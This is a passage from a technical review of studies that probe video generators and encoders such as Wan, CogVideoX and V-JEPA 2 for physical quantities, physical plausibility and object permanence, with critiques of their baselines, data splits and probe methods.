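Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the transformers construct physical information that their input does not carry. Ghorbani objects that, by the data processing inequality, the transformers can only make information already in their input easier to use.

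The size of the gain also depends on how much the averaging weakens the input probe. For quantities that stay constant through a clip, such as gravity, Kneifl and colleagues averaged over time as well as space. Ghorbani points out, for a similar baseline, that a linear probe on such an average gives the same answer whatever the order of the latent frames. Inferring gravity depends on that order, so this probe could hardly have found it, however clearly the clip showed the ball falling. The activations went through the same averaging, but attention had already mixed information from different moments into each of them. The gap of 0.65 for Wan is therefore a fair measure of what the network makes available to a simple probe, but a poor measure of how hard gravity is to compute from the latent. Ghorbani recommends also trying simple fixed transformations of the input, such as the size of the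 change from one frame to the next.

### Gravity from a single latent frame

Kneifl and colleagues also ran a test without averaging over time. They fitted probes to a single moment of the clip, so any information about other moments had to come from the network.

The height of the ball at time s is

z(s) = z₀ + v s − ½ g s²,

where z₀ is the starting height, v the upward launch speed and g gravity. Two positions give an average velocity, and it takes three, spaced by an interval Δ, to calculate gravity:

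g = −[z(s + Δ) − 2z(s) + z(s − Δ)] / Δ².

Gravity is almost invisible within one latent frame, which covers four video frames spanning only an eighth of a second. Over a duration T, a ball's path departs from a straight line by at most gT²/8. At average gravity, this is 0.4 millimetres for one latent frame, while the ball's radius is about 10 centimetres. (CogVideoX's tokens cover eight frames, for which the departure is about 2 millimetres.) Over the whole clip, the departure reaches 28 centimetres, which makes gravity obvious.

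The probes' scores fit this calculation. A probe on one picture does no better than chance. A probe on one frame of the clean latent reaches an R² between 0.07 and 0.12, depending on the model. One on the activations at the same moment, recorded at t = 0.5 from a layer near the middle of the network, reaches between 0.41 and 0.81.

Gravity values are spread evenly between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², so a probe that always predicts 0.20 has a typical error of 0.035. At an R² of 0.12, the error falls only to 0.033. It falls to 0.027 at an R² of 0.41 and to 0.015 at 0.81, which is small enough to tell weak gravity from strong in most clips.

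The comparison favours the latent, which is free of noise here, while the network computed its activations from an input that was half noise. If the activations at the ball still predict gravity much better than the latent at the same place and time, this is probably because attention has brought in information from other latent frames. Kneifl and colleagues describe such quantities as "computed globally but stored locally".

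The controls don't rule out that a probe on activations infers gravity partly from the ball's height. Starting heights and launch speeds come from fixed ranges, so a ball that is low late in the clip has probably fallen under strong gravity. Those ranges imply that height alone accounts for about a fifth of the variance in gravity when measured halfway through the clip, and about half when measured in the last frame. A probe on the averaged pixels or latent around the ball probably can't use this, because averaging discards the ball's position, but an activation may encode it. Height alone can't explain a score of 0.81, but it might explain much of a score of 0.41. Clips in which balls pass through the same height at the same moment under different gravity would show whether the probe relies on height.

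Ghorbani had a similar problem with generated human motion, where a gravity probe mostly measured whether a body floated or fell, and hardly how fast it fell. One resulting recommendation is to check what makes a target vary before interpreting a probe's score on it.

### Where the information sits

The disc around the ball contains only 1–2% of the tokens, about 16 to 31 of the 1,560 in one of Wan's latent frames. Probes on the disc still do much better than probes on the whole-grid average. For gravity, R² rises from 0.13 to 0.92 in Wan, from 0.23 to 0.90 in CogVideoX and from 0.17 to 0.61 in Open-Sora.

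This alone doesn't show that the background tokens lack the information, since a whole-grid average dilutes anything that only a few tokens carry. To test the background directly, Kneifl and colleagues used two discs of the same size away from the ball. One stayed at the mirror image of the ball's starting position, and the other moved along the mirror image of its path. Both gave lower scores than the disc on the ball. The moving disc did better on direction, probably because its changing position reveals where the ball is going. Scores dropped sharply with the fixed disc, most of all in CogVideoX.

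A probe on the ball's central token alone scored 0.04 to 0.09 lower than one on the disc, so other tokens in the disc are informative too. Total momentum, a property of both balls together, is an exception to the pattern, as the whole-grid average gave better scores than the discs in all three models (0.82 against 0.74 in Wan). Probing a property of a single object requires knowing where that object is. The simulator provides the location here, but on real video a tracking program would have to find it, and tracking is least reliable when the object is out of sight.

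The collision scene tests whether information about a ball's speed is localized in time. Each ball has one speed before contact and another after it, and the two are only weakly correlated (r = 0.22). Probes predict each speed best from latent frames on the same side of the collision. But they can also predict the later speed from frames before the collision, reaching 80% of the normal score in Wan, 57% in CogVideoX and 51% in Open-Sora. When they predict the earlier speed from frames after the collision, they reach 67%, 51% and 10%, respectively.

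The networks didn't have to predict anything to produce the first result, which Kneifl and colleagues call anticipation. At t = 0.5 the input includes the frames after the collision, mixed half and half with noise, so a network could compute the later speed from those frames and copy it to earlier ones. It could also calculate that speed from the balls' masses and paths, and this experiment can't distinguish the two methods. Running the same test on a causal model, such as the token-based Cosmos-Predict1, could distinguish them because a causal model can't use later frames.

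### New scenes

A probe fitted on one scene may have learned incidental details of that scene, such as how a moving ball looks against a wooden floor. Kneifl and colleagues therefore tested their probes on four altered scenes, each with a single change.

Without any adjustment, the probes mostly failed. R² was negative in 26 of 57 tests, with a median of 0.16. Their predictions still rose and fell with the true values, at a median correlation of 0.896, so the main error was in scale. When a soda can replaced the rolling ball, for example, Wan's speed probe had an R² of −2.27 but a correlation of 0.97. To correct the scale, they fitted two numbers on ten videos from the new scene,

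q̂ = a (w · h) + b,

where w is the old probe's weights, h the activation, a a gain and b an offset. Wan's score for the speed of the can then rose to 0.94. Because w doesn't change, the probe still uses the same combination of activations as before.

With this recalibration, the median R² over all tests was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.981 and 0.977 in the original scenes. For Open-Sora, the median fell from 0.842 to 0.295. The table gives the median for each change.

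| Change | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden floor to checkerboard | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Ball to soda can | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Two balls to five | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Camera overhead to oblique side view | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

No one could have predicted Open-Sora's failure from its scores in the original scenes, where its speed probe reached 0.91. A high score on held-out clips of the same kind is poor evidence that a probe will work elsewhere, even in another simulated scene. Whole-grid probes did badly for every model. After recalibration, they worked only when the can replaced the ball, the only change that kept the same background and number of objects.

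The change of camera is the most informative test because it helps distinguish whether the probes read physical speed or motion across the image. Seen from directly above, speed in metres per second is proportional to speed in pixels per second, so a probe could learn either. From the side, a ball rolling away from the camera crosses fewer pixels than one rolling past it at the same physical speed. The recalibrated speed probes scored 0.54 for Wan and 0.47 for CogVideoX on the side view. New probes fitted on that view scored 0.91 and 0.92, so the activations still contained the speed in a linear form. The old probes had apparently learned, at least in part, to read motion across the image. Kneifl and colleagues note that they tested whether the models hold physical states, not whether the models apply the laws that connect those states.

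All of these clips also came from the simulator and obeyed its physics, so the experiments couldn't reveal a case where a generator encodes the right speed internally but draws the wrong one. Ghorbani proposes a test for this that would record a video model's internal state while it generates, use the fall rate of a tracked object in the finished video as the label, and compare the probe's estimate with the model's provisional version of the clip at the same step.

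### Speed and direction in video encoders

Esmati and colleagues probed three smaller generators on simple animations of a ball flying along a parabola, using latents recovered by running the sampler backwards. Linear probes predicted the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99. The R² for starting velocity was 0.88 with the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan and about 0.99 with CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. Probes did about as well on two models that don't generate frames, V-JEPA 2 and the encoder VideoMAE, which was trained to fill in the missing pixels of partly hidden videos. Given the input baselines above, high scores for position and velocity are weak evidence of what any of these networks has computed.

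Joseph and colleagues tested how deep in an encoder such quantities become readable by probing every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They used simulated clips, each two-thirds of a second long, of a ball moving in a straight line, seen from above. One set had 392 clips, covering eight directions, seven constant speeds and seven starting positions. The other had 280 clips in which the ball started at rest and accelerated steadily. Their main probes used the average over all patches, without selecting a disc around the ball.

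Speed was readable from the first layers. Direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network, which is also where probes begin to separate possible events from impossible ones. Speed may be readable this early because each of V-JEPA 2's input blocks spans two frames. A faster ball causes more change between the frames, and the total change is still detectable after averaging over the picture. Averaging loses direction more easily, because the same local change in brightness can mean leftward motion at one edge of the ball and rightward motion at the other.

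They also found that the size of the acceleration can be read from the early layers, and concluded that the network doesn't first compute velocity and then derive acceleration from it. The clips don't support so strong a conclusion. In every clip, the ball starts at rest and accelerates steadily for two-thirds of a second, so its average speed is always about a third of its acceleration. A probe that reads only speed would therefore also predict acceleration correctly. Kneifl's projectiles are a better test, because their launch speeds vary independently of gravity.

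Joseph and colleagues studied how V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers, stores direction by fitting probes to individual patches. In the early layers, each patch contained only part of the information, tied to its location, and a probe had to combine many patches to get a modest score. This changed abruptly between layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0). From layer 8 on, a single patch could be enough to read the direction, and probes fitted on one half of the picture began to work on the other half. Direction had spread across the patches, whereas Kneifl and colleagues found motion concentrated at the ball.

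The two studies also disagree about depth, since direction is readable from the generators' first layers. This disagreement probably comes partly from the probes. A disc centred on the ball removes most of the background and makes direction so easy to find that Wan's input alone gives 0.92 for one component. Joseph and colleagues did not use such a disc.

The difference in location is harder to explain away, but it may come from the training task. V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict the content of missing blocks from visible ones, which may favor patches that carry information about the rest of the scene. A diffusion transformer has to output the latent at each token's own position, so the ball's velocity is less useful at a token on the bare floor. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because the moving disc in Kneifl's test retained some information about direction. Neither group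 ran its test on the other's models, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the networks or the methods.

In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues probed the same two families of encoders for camera movement and got their best results at 60–70% of the network's depth, so a third of the way through is not a general threshold for motion either. Anyone monitoring an encoder would have to choose a layer separately for each property.

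### Games with a memory to check against

An Atari console's memory stores the exact positions of the ball and paddles during a game. Zhang used these positions as labels for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, and probed two small world models that had learned to simulate the games. IRIS turns each picture into 16 codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND is a diffusion model that compresses the picture in a narrow middle stage, the bottleneck, then expands it.

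Probes for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout reach an R² of 0.83 on IRIS's tokenizer and only 0.85 on its transformer, where the score hardly changes from layer to layer. Vertical position is harder to recover, with an R² of 0.58. In Pong, which has no bricks to confuse with the ball, R² for ball position is 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

DIAMOND's results for Breakout depend heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe on the bottleneck scores 0.81 for the ball's horizontal position, but on one of the later stages it scores −0.27, worse than always predicting the average. A small nonlinear probe on that same stage scores 0.91, so linear probes alone would have wrongly suggested that the stage doesn't encode the ball's position. The low input baselines in Kneifl's table may be misleadingly low for the same reason, since they all come from linear probes.

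Zhang suggests that IRIS's tokenizer handles where things are while its transformer handles how they move, which would explain why the transformer adds so little. The experiment can't confirm this, because its labels describe single frames, and the ball, the paddle and the score are all on the screen. Subtracting successive ball positions recorded in the console's memory would give the ball's velocity, which no single frame shows. Probing for that velocity, with the tokenizer's codes as the baseline, would be a much better test of the transformer.

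## Reading whether an event is physically possible

A plausibility probe needs only clips labeled as physically possible or impossible, whereas a probe for speed or gravity needs the true value stored by a simulator. The plausibility test comes from research on infants, in which psychologists show babies two similar events, one of them impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. If the babies look longer at the impossible event, the psychologists infer that it violated the babies' expectations.

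### Matched videos

Most of these studies use the IntPhys benchmark, which applies the test to computer-generated clips. Its impossible clips violate object permanence (an object vanishes or appears), shape constancy (a cube turns into a cone) or spatio-temporal continuity (an object does not follow a continuous path). According to Ghorbani, the development set has 360 videos covering 90 scenarios, with two possible and two impossible versions of each scenario.

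A designer can make such a scenario from two beginnings and two endings, one of each with a ball and one without, by splicing them in all four combinations. The ball is present throughout or absent throughout in the two possible versions, and it vanishes or appears from nowhere in the two impossible ones. Every frame occurs in one possible and one impossible version, so no single frame shows whether the version is possible.

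InfLevel also tests gravity and solidity, the rule that objects can't pass through each other. IntPhys 2 uses photorealistic scenes with moving cameras and is much harder. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) consists of pairs of similar videos with opposite answers to the same question.

The studies score these tests in four ways, with different chance levels:

- Per-video accuracy is the share of clips that the probe labels correctly one at a time. Guessing gives 50%.
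- Pairwise accuracy is the share of matched pairs in which the possible clip gets the higher plausibility score. Guessing again gives 50%, but the task is easier because whatever the two clips have in common cancels out.
- Violation-of-expectation (VOE) accuracy is the share of scenes in which both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. Guessing gives only 17%, because any two of the four clips could come out on top and just one of the six combinations is right.
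- Pair consistency is the share of pairs in which the probe labels both clips correctly. Independent guesses give 25%.

### The Physics Emergence Zone

Joseph and colleagues used IntPhys to fit linear probes for physical plausibility to every layer of V-JEPA 2. Probe accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, then rose abruptly to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. They called this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. It occurred at the same relative depth in the Large, Huge and Giant versions and for all three kinds of violation. Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network and fell again towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 encoder showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones had no reliable transition.

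The name may be too narrow. Joseph and colleagues probed the same layers for other tasks and found that the ability to tell shuffled videos from intact ones appeared at about the same depth, while counting objects, classifying images and recognising actions showed no such jump. The ability that appears a third of the way through could therefore be a general one to register whether the frames of a clip fit together in time. An object that vanishes between two frames both violates physics and breaks the continuity of the video.

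Direction of motion becomes readable at this depth too, so the network might use it to judge plausibility. The researchers tested this by comparing the weights of the two sets of probes. The directions in activation space that predict motion captured 7–13% of those that predict plausibility, about as much as random directions would. They conclude that the network does not reuse its representation of motion, but the comparison is too weak to establish this. The motion probes were fitted on clips of a single ball and the plausibility probes on IntPhys. Weights fitted on a few hundred clips in a space of 1,024 dimensions also contain a lot of noise, which makes any two probes look unrelated. Measuring the overlap between two plausibility probes fitted on different clips would show how much noise alone can lower the figure.

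The depth of the transition also depends on the readout. Joseph and colleagues trained new V-JEPA predictors on the output of each encoder layer and used forecast error to tell possible clips from impossible ones. The middle layers again gave the best results, but the first layer also did well, even though a linear probe on it fails. Presumably the predictor had learned to do the missing computation.

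### Running a generator backwards

Esmati and colleagues put the same question to three video generators: the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. They encoded each benchmark clip and ran the sampler backwards with the approximate step described earlier, which uses the predicted direction v at the point already known. For a step of size Δ, the error is proportional to Δ², and over the whole path it adds up to at most about

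M Δ (e^L − 1) / L,

where M is the fastest rate at which v changes along the path and L measures how strongly v responds to a change in the latent. Using five times as many steps therefore cuts the bound to a fifth. Because they give no estimate of M or L for the three models, the formula shows how the error shrinks but not how large it is.

The output of every transformer block could be recorded at each of 100 steps. A separate linear probe for each block and noise level used this output, averaged over all tokens. Halfway along the path, the probes on Wan's blocks averaged 81.27% per-video accuracy across the categories of IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 Large. All three generators averaged higher than all four encoders, which were two sizes each of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE.

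Averaging over blocks favours networks in which plausibility becomes readable early. Joseph and colleagues' results suggest that about a third of V-JEPA 2's layers score near chance. If the other two thirds scored 85%, the average would be 73%, close to the 71.36% that Esmati and colleagues report. Wan's best block reached 88.90%, within the 85–95% range that Joseph and colleagues found for V-JEPA 2, so someone who can choose the layer may find no advantage in using the generator. The setup also matters, since the unmodified V-JEPA 2 scored only 78.3% on IntPhys in Joseph and colleagues' later attention experiment.

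The best blocks were the 22nd of 30 in Wan, the 21st of 30 in CogVideoX and the 17th of 28 in LTX, all deeper than the transition in V-JEPA 2. Corrupting other blocks changed the generated video more. At every noise level except zero, each model had at least one block above 76%, so plausibility was readable along most of the denoising path. However, an inverted latent at high noise still contains nearly everything about the clip.

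Probe accuracy depended strongly on the number of backward steps. With 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the video with only a mild loss of quality, but Wan's probe accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy, and a more accurate integration method restored part of it at 20 steps. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the physical signal belongs to the exact path the model would follow, and that a coarse approximation of that path loses it.

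A simpler explanation is that coarse steps add an error that varies from clip to clip and obscures the small differences between matched videos. Leaving the exact path does not destroy physical information in general, since Kneifl and colleagues decoded gravity from Wan even though their added random noise takes the latent off the path. The drop to 0.57 is a reason for anyone probing inverted clips to check that the score has levelled off as the number of steps grows, because a good reconstruction does not guarantee that it has.

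The models' order reversed when the target was a number. On the parabolic flights described earlier, probes read launch speed less accurately from Wan than from the other two models. Esmati and colleagues suggest that Wan's activations, which have 1,536 components against 1,920 and 2,048 in the others, have room only for the coarse course of events and lose finer detail. This is a guess, since the three models differ in many other ways, and the IntPhys 2 results count against it because LTX, which has the most components, did best there.

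### What the latent already contains

Linear probes on the autoencoder's latent scored 50%. Esmati and colleagues therefore argue that the generator's input contains no plausibility signal and that the generator constructs it. Ghorbani tested this argument on the IntPhys development set with Wan's autoencoder.

| Readout of the clean latent | Pairwise accuracy | Per-video accuracy |
|---|---|---|
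| Average over time and space | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| Every latent frame, on a 4 × 4 grid | 54.4% | 50.9% |
| Size of the change between latent frames, on the same grid | 77.9% | 61.8% |
| The last two together | 79.6% | 62.1% |

The method in the third row needs no training beyond the linear probe. For each cell of the grid, Ghorbani took the absolute difference between one latent frame and the next. In 1,000 refits with shuffled labels, the combined readout never did as well as it did with the true labels. The latent therefore contains information about plausibility in a form that a linear probe can't read directly.

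Ghorbani points out that averaging over time hides an object's disappearance, but this doesn't explain why the probe in the second row fails, since it keeps every latent frame. Splicing would explain it. A linear probe adds up contributions from the frames, so its score for a clip is a contribution a from the beginning plus a contribution b from the ending. With subscript 1 for "ball" and 0 for "no ball", the four scores are

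possible: a₁ + b₁ and a₀ + b₀; impossible: a₁ + b₀ and a₀ + b₁.

The two possible clips have the same sum as the two impossible ones. If we compare each possible clip with each impossible one, the differences are b₁ − b₀, a₁ − a₀ and the negatives of these two. Whatever the weights, two of the four comparisons are right and two are wrong. A linear probe on the frames of such a scenario must therefore score 50%, even if the ball's disappearance is obvious to any viewer. A real latent frame also depends a little on its neighbours, so the scores can differ slightly from 50%. The size of a change is not subject to this constraint because it depends on frames from both sides of the splice.

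The benchmark's design would thus produce a linear baseline at chance, so that result is poor evidence about what the latent contains. The comparison is also uneven, because Wan's latent has 16 numbers when averaged over the clip, while its activations have 1,536.

The transformer probably makes plausibility much easier to read. Its per-video accuracy is 81%, compared with 62% for the latent, although the two figures cover different sets of clips.

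In the retest, a readout that registers only how much each region changes from one latent frame to the next still gets about 80% of the IntPhys pairs right, even though it keeps no information about an object behind a screen. Many of the violations therefore probably leave a visible trace when they happen, so a high IntPhys score does not by itself show that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

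### Why the rankings differ

*Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the ranking that puts generators first. The study compared three generations of V-JEPA, two VideoMAE encoders and the 13-billion-parameter LTX-Video, and concluded that physical information is most accessible in V-JEPA. It used three kinds of probe. A linear probe and a small nonlinear probe read the average over all tokens, while an attention probe reads the separate tokens and can compare different moments of the clip.

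| Model | IntPhys 2, linear (per video) | IntPhys 2, linear (VOE) | IntPhys 2, attention (VOE) | MVP, linear (pairs) | MVP, attention (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 59.3% | 51.0% | 56.9% | 48.7% | 94.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 58.8% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 47.3% | 93.3% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 58.8% | 35.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% | 93.7% |
| VideoMAE | 58.3% | 35.3% | 58.8% | 37.5% | 92.0% |
| LTX-Video | 61.8% | 49.0% | 47.1% | 50.0% | 84.3% |

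V-JEPA's lead comes from the attention probe. With linear probes, LTX-Video is level with the best encoder or slightly ahead. Esmati and colleagues also tried linear probes on IntPhys 2. Every model scored between about 55% and 68% per video, and the generators did about as well as the encoders. The two research groups' results agree when they used the same benchmark and type of probe.

The disagreement is between linear probes on IntPhys and InfLevel and attention probes on IntPhys 2 and MVP. Several other differences could have contributed:

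| | Esmati and colleagues | Punzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of LTX | 2 billion parameters | 13 billion, distilled to need fewer steps |
| Frames given to LTX | 97 | 16 |
| How the noisy latent arises | Sampler run backwards | Ten set noise levels |
| Layers probed | Every block | Four depths |
| Main score | Average over blocks | Best layer |

The number of frames may matter most. LTX's autoencoder packs each block of 32 by 32 pixels and eight frames into one token, so a clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels yields only 100 to 150 tokens. V-JEPA turned the same number of frames, at 384 by 384 pixels, into 4,608 tokens. An attention probe looking for a brief event in one corner of the frame therefore has far more tokens to draw on in V-JEPA. Some of the lead that Punzo and colleagues attribute to V-JEPA's training objective could come from this difference in token count, and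 they acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the objective from scale and training setup.

Reporting the best layer, by contrast, favors LTX-Video, which had 40 combinations of layer and noise level, and so more chances of a lucky high score than the encoders, which had four layers each. The effect of how the noisy latent was obtained is harder to judge. Esmati and colleagues would expect directly added noise to weaken the signal, but LTX-Video's linear scores on IntPhys 2 are similar in both studies, so these results do not require that explanation.

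The IntPhys 2 figures also rest on only 51 test scenes, so each scene is worth about two percentage points of VOE accuracy. With attention probes, V-JEPA 2.1 got 34 scenes right and LTX-Video got 24. With linear probes, the original V-JEPA got 26 and LTX-Video got 25. MVP has nearly 1,000 test pairs, so the ten-point gap there between V-JEPA and LTX-Video is much more reliable. The attention probe on VideoMAE-v2 scored 15.7% on IntPhys 2, which is chance level, and doubled its score after longer training.

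Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames of the test clips to test whether the fitted probes relied on their order. On IntPhys 2, the score of LTX-Video's attention probe fell from 47% to 22%, near chance, whereas the original V-JEPA's score did not change. They read V-JEPA's result as a sign that its probe exploits biases in the data. A less damaging explanation is that the probe could recognise a violation without following the event, because a clip that shows a red cube in some frames and a blue one in the same place in others is suspicious in any order. On MVP, shuffling lowered every model's score, and repeating a single frame removed between 71% and 97% of the attention probes' scores, so success there depends on several moments of the clip.

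### Matched clips on both sides of the split

A plausibility probe should be tested on scenarios that were not in its training data. Punzo and colleagues therefore kept all four clips of a scene, and both clips of an MVP pair, in the same split. Ghorbani did the same with IntPhys. Joseph and colleagues used grouped cross-validation but do not say what they grouped by.

Esmati and colleagues say they randomly assigned 60% of the "scenes" to training and 40% to testing, and do not mention keeping matched clips together. They also refer to 180 plausible scenes in IntPhys. The development set has 180 possible videos but only 90 scenarios, so a "scene" is probably a single video. If so, many test clips came from the same scenarios as training clips.

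Having clips of the same scenario on both sides of the split could raise or lower accuracy. Recognising a scenario does not help, because each has as many possible as impossible clips. It can even lower accuracy, because when three clips of a scenario are in the training set, two of them have the opposite label to the one left out. But the two impossible clips may violate physics at the same place and moment, and a probe that has learned what this looks like in one could recognise it in the other without learning anything that applies to new scenarios. Wan's probes had 1,536 weights and about 216 training clips from IntPhys, so they could easily have memorised such details. Refitting them with all clips of a scenario on the same side of the split would show whether the 81% accuracy holds, and would need no new activations.

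### Likelihood without a probe

Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *LikePhys*, avoid this problem because they fit nothing. They compare how well a diffusion model can denoise a physically valid video and an invalid counterpart. For a model trained like Wan, the loss on a clip is

L(clip) = average over t and ε of ‖v_θ(z_t, t) − (z_0 − ε)‖²,

where v_θ is the model's prediction and z_0 − ε the direction it should have predicted. Diffusion models learn by lowering this loss on their training videos. A lower loss roughly means that the model treats the clip as more likely, though the loss is only a stand-in, because it comes from a bound on the likelihood. Unlikely colours and textures also raise the loss, so the test needs matched clips in which these cancel out.

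The Plausibility Preference Error measures how often a model prefers the physically invalid video. It agreed with human preferences better than existing automatic evaluators did across twelve scenarios from four areas of physics. Current models did poorly on complex and chaotic motion, but larger models and more generous inference settings gave better results.

In the likelihood test, a lower loss on valid clips shows that physical regularities affect what the model would generate, because the loss comes from the same prediction that drives generation. The test can miss distinctions that a probe can detect but the model never uses, and it can't show in which layer a computation happens. A plausibility probe may also partly measure likelihood, because impossible clips are unusual for the model and could change its activations for that reason alone.

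### Do the models know more than they show?

The title of the paper by Esmati and colleagues makes a claim about both what the models encode and what they draw. Their probes address what the models encode, and they rely on other studies for what the models draw. One of these, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), trained diffusion models on simulated two-dimensional motion and collisions, then had them continue a clip from its first frames in three settings: values like those in training, values outside that range, and new combinations of familiar elements. Within the training range, the models generalised perfectly. According to Esmati and colleagues' summary, even larger models failed outside that range and imitated the nearest training example.

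These failures and the successful probes come from different models. Kang and colleagues trained their own generators, while Esmati and colleagues probed Wan, CogVideoX and LTX and did not measure how often these three break the same laws when generating video. Esmati and colleagues used simulated flights from Kang and colleagues' dataset to decode launch position and speed, but those flights were physically correct and the models received them as input. Neither group recorded a model's activations while it was generating an incorrect path for a ball.

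The labels also limit what a plausibility probe can reveal. An IntPhys clip is impossible because of something that happens in its frames, and at t = 0.5 the generator receives the whole clip, including what follows the violation. A correct answer from the probe therefore means that the network detected a violation in the footage it was given. A model could detect that a ball has vanished without working out where it should have gone, which is harder.

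Probing a model on videos it generated itself tests the claim more directly. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) encoded videos generated by CogVideoX-2B, added noise and used human ratings of physical plausibility as labels. Their best linear probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.638, against 0.537 for the latent and 0.5 for guessing. The signal is much weaker than on IntPhys. The raters also saw only the finished frames, so the probe predicts faults that a viewer can already see.

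The evidence supports the claim that a linear probe can often classify footage as physically possible or impossible from the activations of a generator that receives it. This is narrower than the title suggests. A stricter test could apply both the denoising loss from *LikePhys* and the plausibility probes to the same model and matched clips. If Wan's loss were about the same for the possible and impossible versions, but a probe fitted on separate scenarios still identified the possible one, Wan's activations would contain a distinction that its predictions do not reflect.

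## Testing what models keep of an object that is hidden

Many of the impossible events in IntPhys leave a visible trace, so a plausibility probe can detect them even if the model keeps no record of what is behind a screen. Testing for such a record requires two scenes that differ only in what is hidden. Xie and Alanwar (2026) built pairs of this kind for V-JEPA 2 in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*. They had first tried filmed magic tricks, but V-JEPA 2's forecast error followed the amount of motion rather than the moments viewers had rated as surprising. From the error alone, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked an expectation about the hidden object or the error was a poor measure of one.

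### Two worlds and a missing region

The scenes are simple animations at 7.5 frames per second. A ball moves along a horizontal row at constant speed, with up to four rectangles drifting above it as distractors. At a set frame, the ball either carries on or disappears. The two versions, which Xie and Alanwar call worlds, have the same pixels before that frame and afterwards differ only in the band where the ball would travel.

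The test then has four steps:

1. The researchers take a window of 32 frames, starting four frames before the event, and remove the band's tokens from the event onwards.
2. V-JEPA 2's encoder turns the remaining tokens into vectors, and its predictor infers the vectors for the missing ones.
3. The same encoder processes each complete world. This gives two sets of reference vectors for the band, one with the ball and one without.
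4. The researchers check which reference is closer to the predictor's output around the ball's expected position.

Both networks keep their released weights. Each token covers two frames, so there is one comparison every 0.27 seconds. In this main version, the ball is hidden only because part of the video is missing, so the correct prediction is a visible ball. In a second version, an opaque box closes over the ball, stays still or moves along the row, and opens after 0.5 to 2.9 seconds. The comparison in this version covers the inside of the box as it opens.

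Xie and Alanwar measure how the prediction compares with the two worlds by a signed distance,

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖,

where ẑ is the predictor's output, z_present and z_absent are the references, and the bars add up the absolute differences between components. The result is 1 if the prediction matches the world with the ball, −1 if it matches the empty one, and 0 if it is equally far from both. Suppose the prediction is 0.60 from "absent" and 0.63 from "present", and the two references are 1.00 apart. Then e = (0.60 − 0.63) / 1.00 = −0.03, and the decision is "absent", even though the prediction is almost as close to one world as to the other.

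They call the method a belief probe and report the share of 60 scenes in which the decision is "present". This share is not a probability inside the model. When the share is near 0.5, its sampling error is about 0.13 either way.

A predictor without memory would fill the gap with background and score near 0, rather than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, unless it had a general tendency to put objects into gaps. To measure that tendency, the researchers run a never-shown control in which they draw no ball, or close a box that never contained one, so every "present" answer is an error.

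In the exit control, a ball on the same row leaves the frame exactly when the band goes missing or the box closes. Earlier frames showed a ball, but there is none in the tested region. If this control scores as high as the main condition, the model represents a ball somewhere in the scene but has not tied it to the right place.

### A moving ball, a stationary ball and a ball in a box

The table gives the share of "present" decisions for V-JEPA 2 Huge, grouped by how long ago the ball was last visible. In the last two rows, the predictor's output is replaced with a copy of the encoder's vectors from the last moment the ball was visible, to show how a frozen picture would score.

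| Condition | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Same band, no ball ever drawn | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Same band, no ball ever drawn | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Copy of the last view, moving ball | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Copy of the last view, stationary ball | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

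For a moving ball, the share falls from 0.92 to 0.00 within 0.27 seconds. The Large version drops from 0.58 to 0.00 and the Giant version from 0.98 to 0.17, so a bigger model doesn't solve the problem. A bigger ball doesn't either, since the results were much the same for radii from 4 to 32 pixels.

A stationary ball should be easier, because the predictor only has to keep it in the same place. From 0.53 seconds on, the decision is "present" in 41% of scenes on average for the Huge version, 16% for Large and 13% for Giant, compared with at most 7% for the controls. Copying the last view gives an average of 97–98%, so the predictor retains less information about a motionless ball than the last frame it received contained.

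Xie and Alanwar added a third reference, with the ball stopped where it was last seen, to test whether the prediction still contained the moving ball but lagged behind its true position. From 0.8 seconds on, the prediction was closest to the empty world in 60–97% of cases. They also left the last four frames of the band visible, so the ball appeared at both ends of the gap. This changed the prediction only in the step next to the reappearance, and only from 0.00 to 0.15. The predictor seems to fill a gap mostly from what is directly beside it.

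The predictor does no better with the box. When the ball is in a moving box, the share is 0.05 after half a second and 0.00 after two seconds. When the box is stationary, the share never exceeds 0.17.

### The gap between encoder and predictor

The encoder does much better on the same kind of scene. A linear probe on its activations detects a visible ball with 1.00 accuracy, even at a radius of 4 pixels. In clips where the box closes over the ball and never reopens, a probe on the box's tokens identifies what is inside with 0.91–1.00 accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds.

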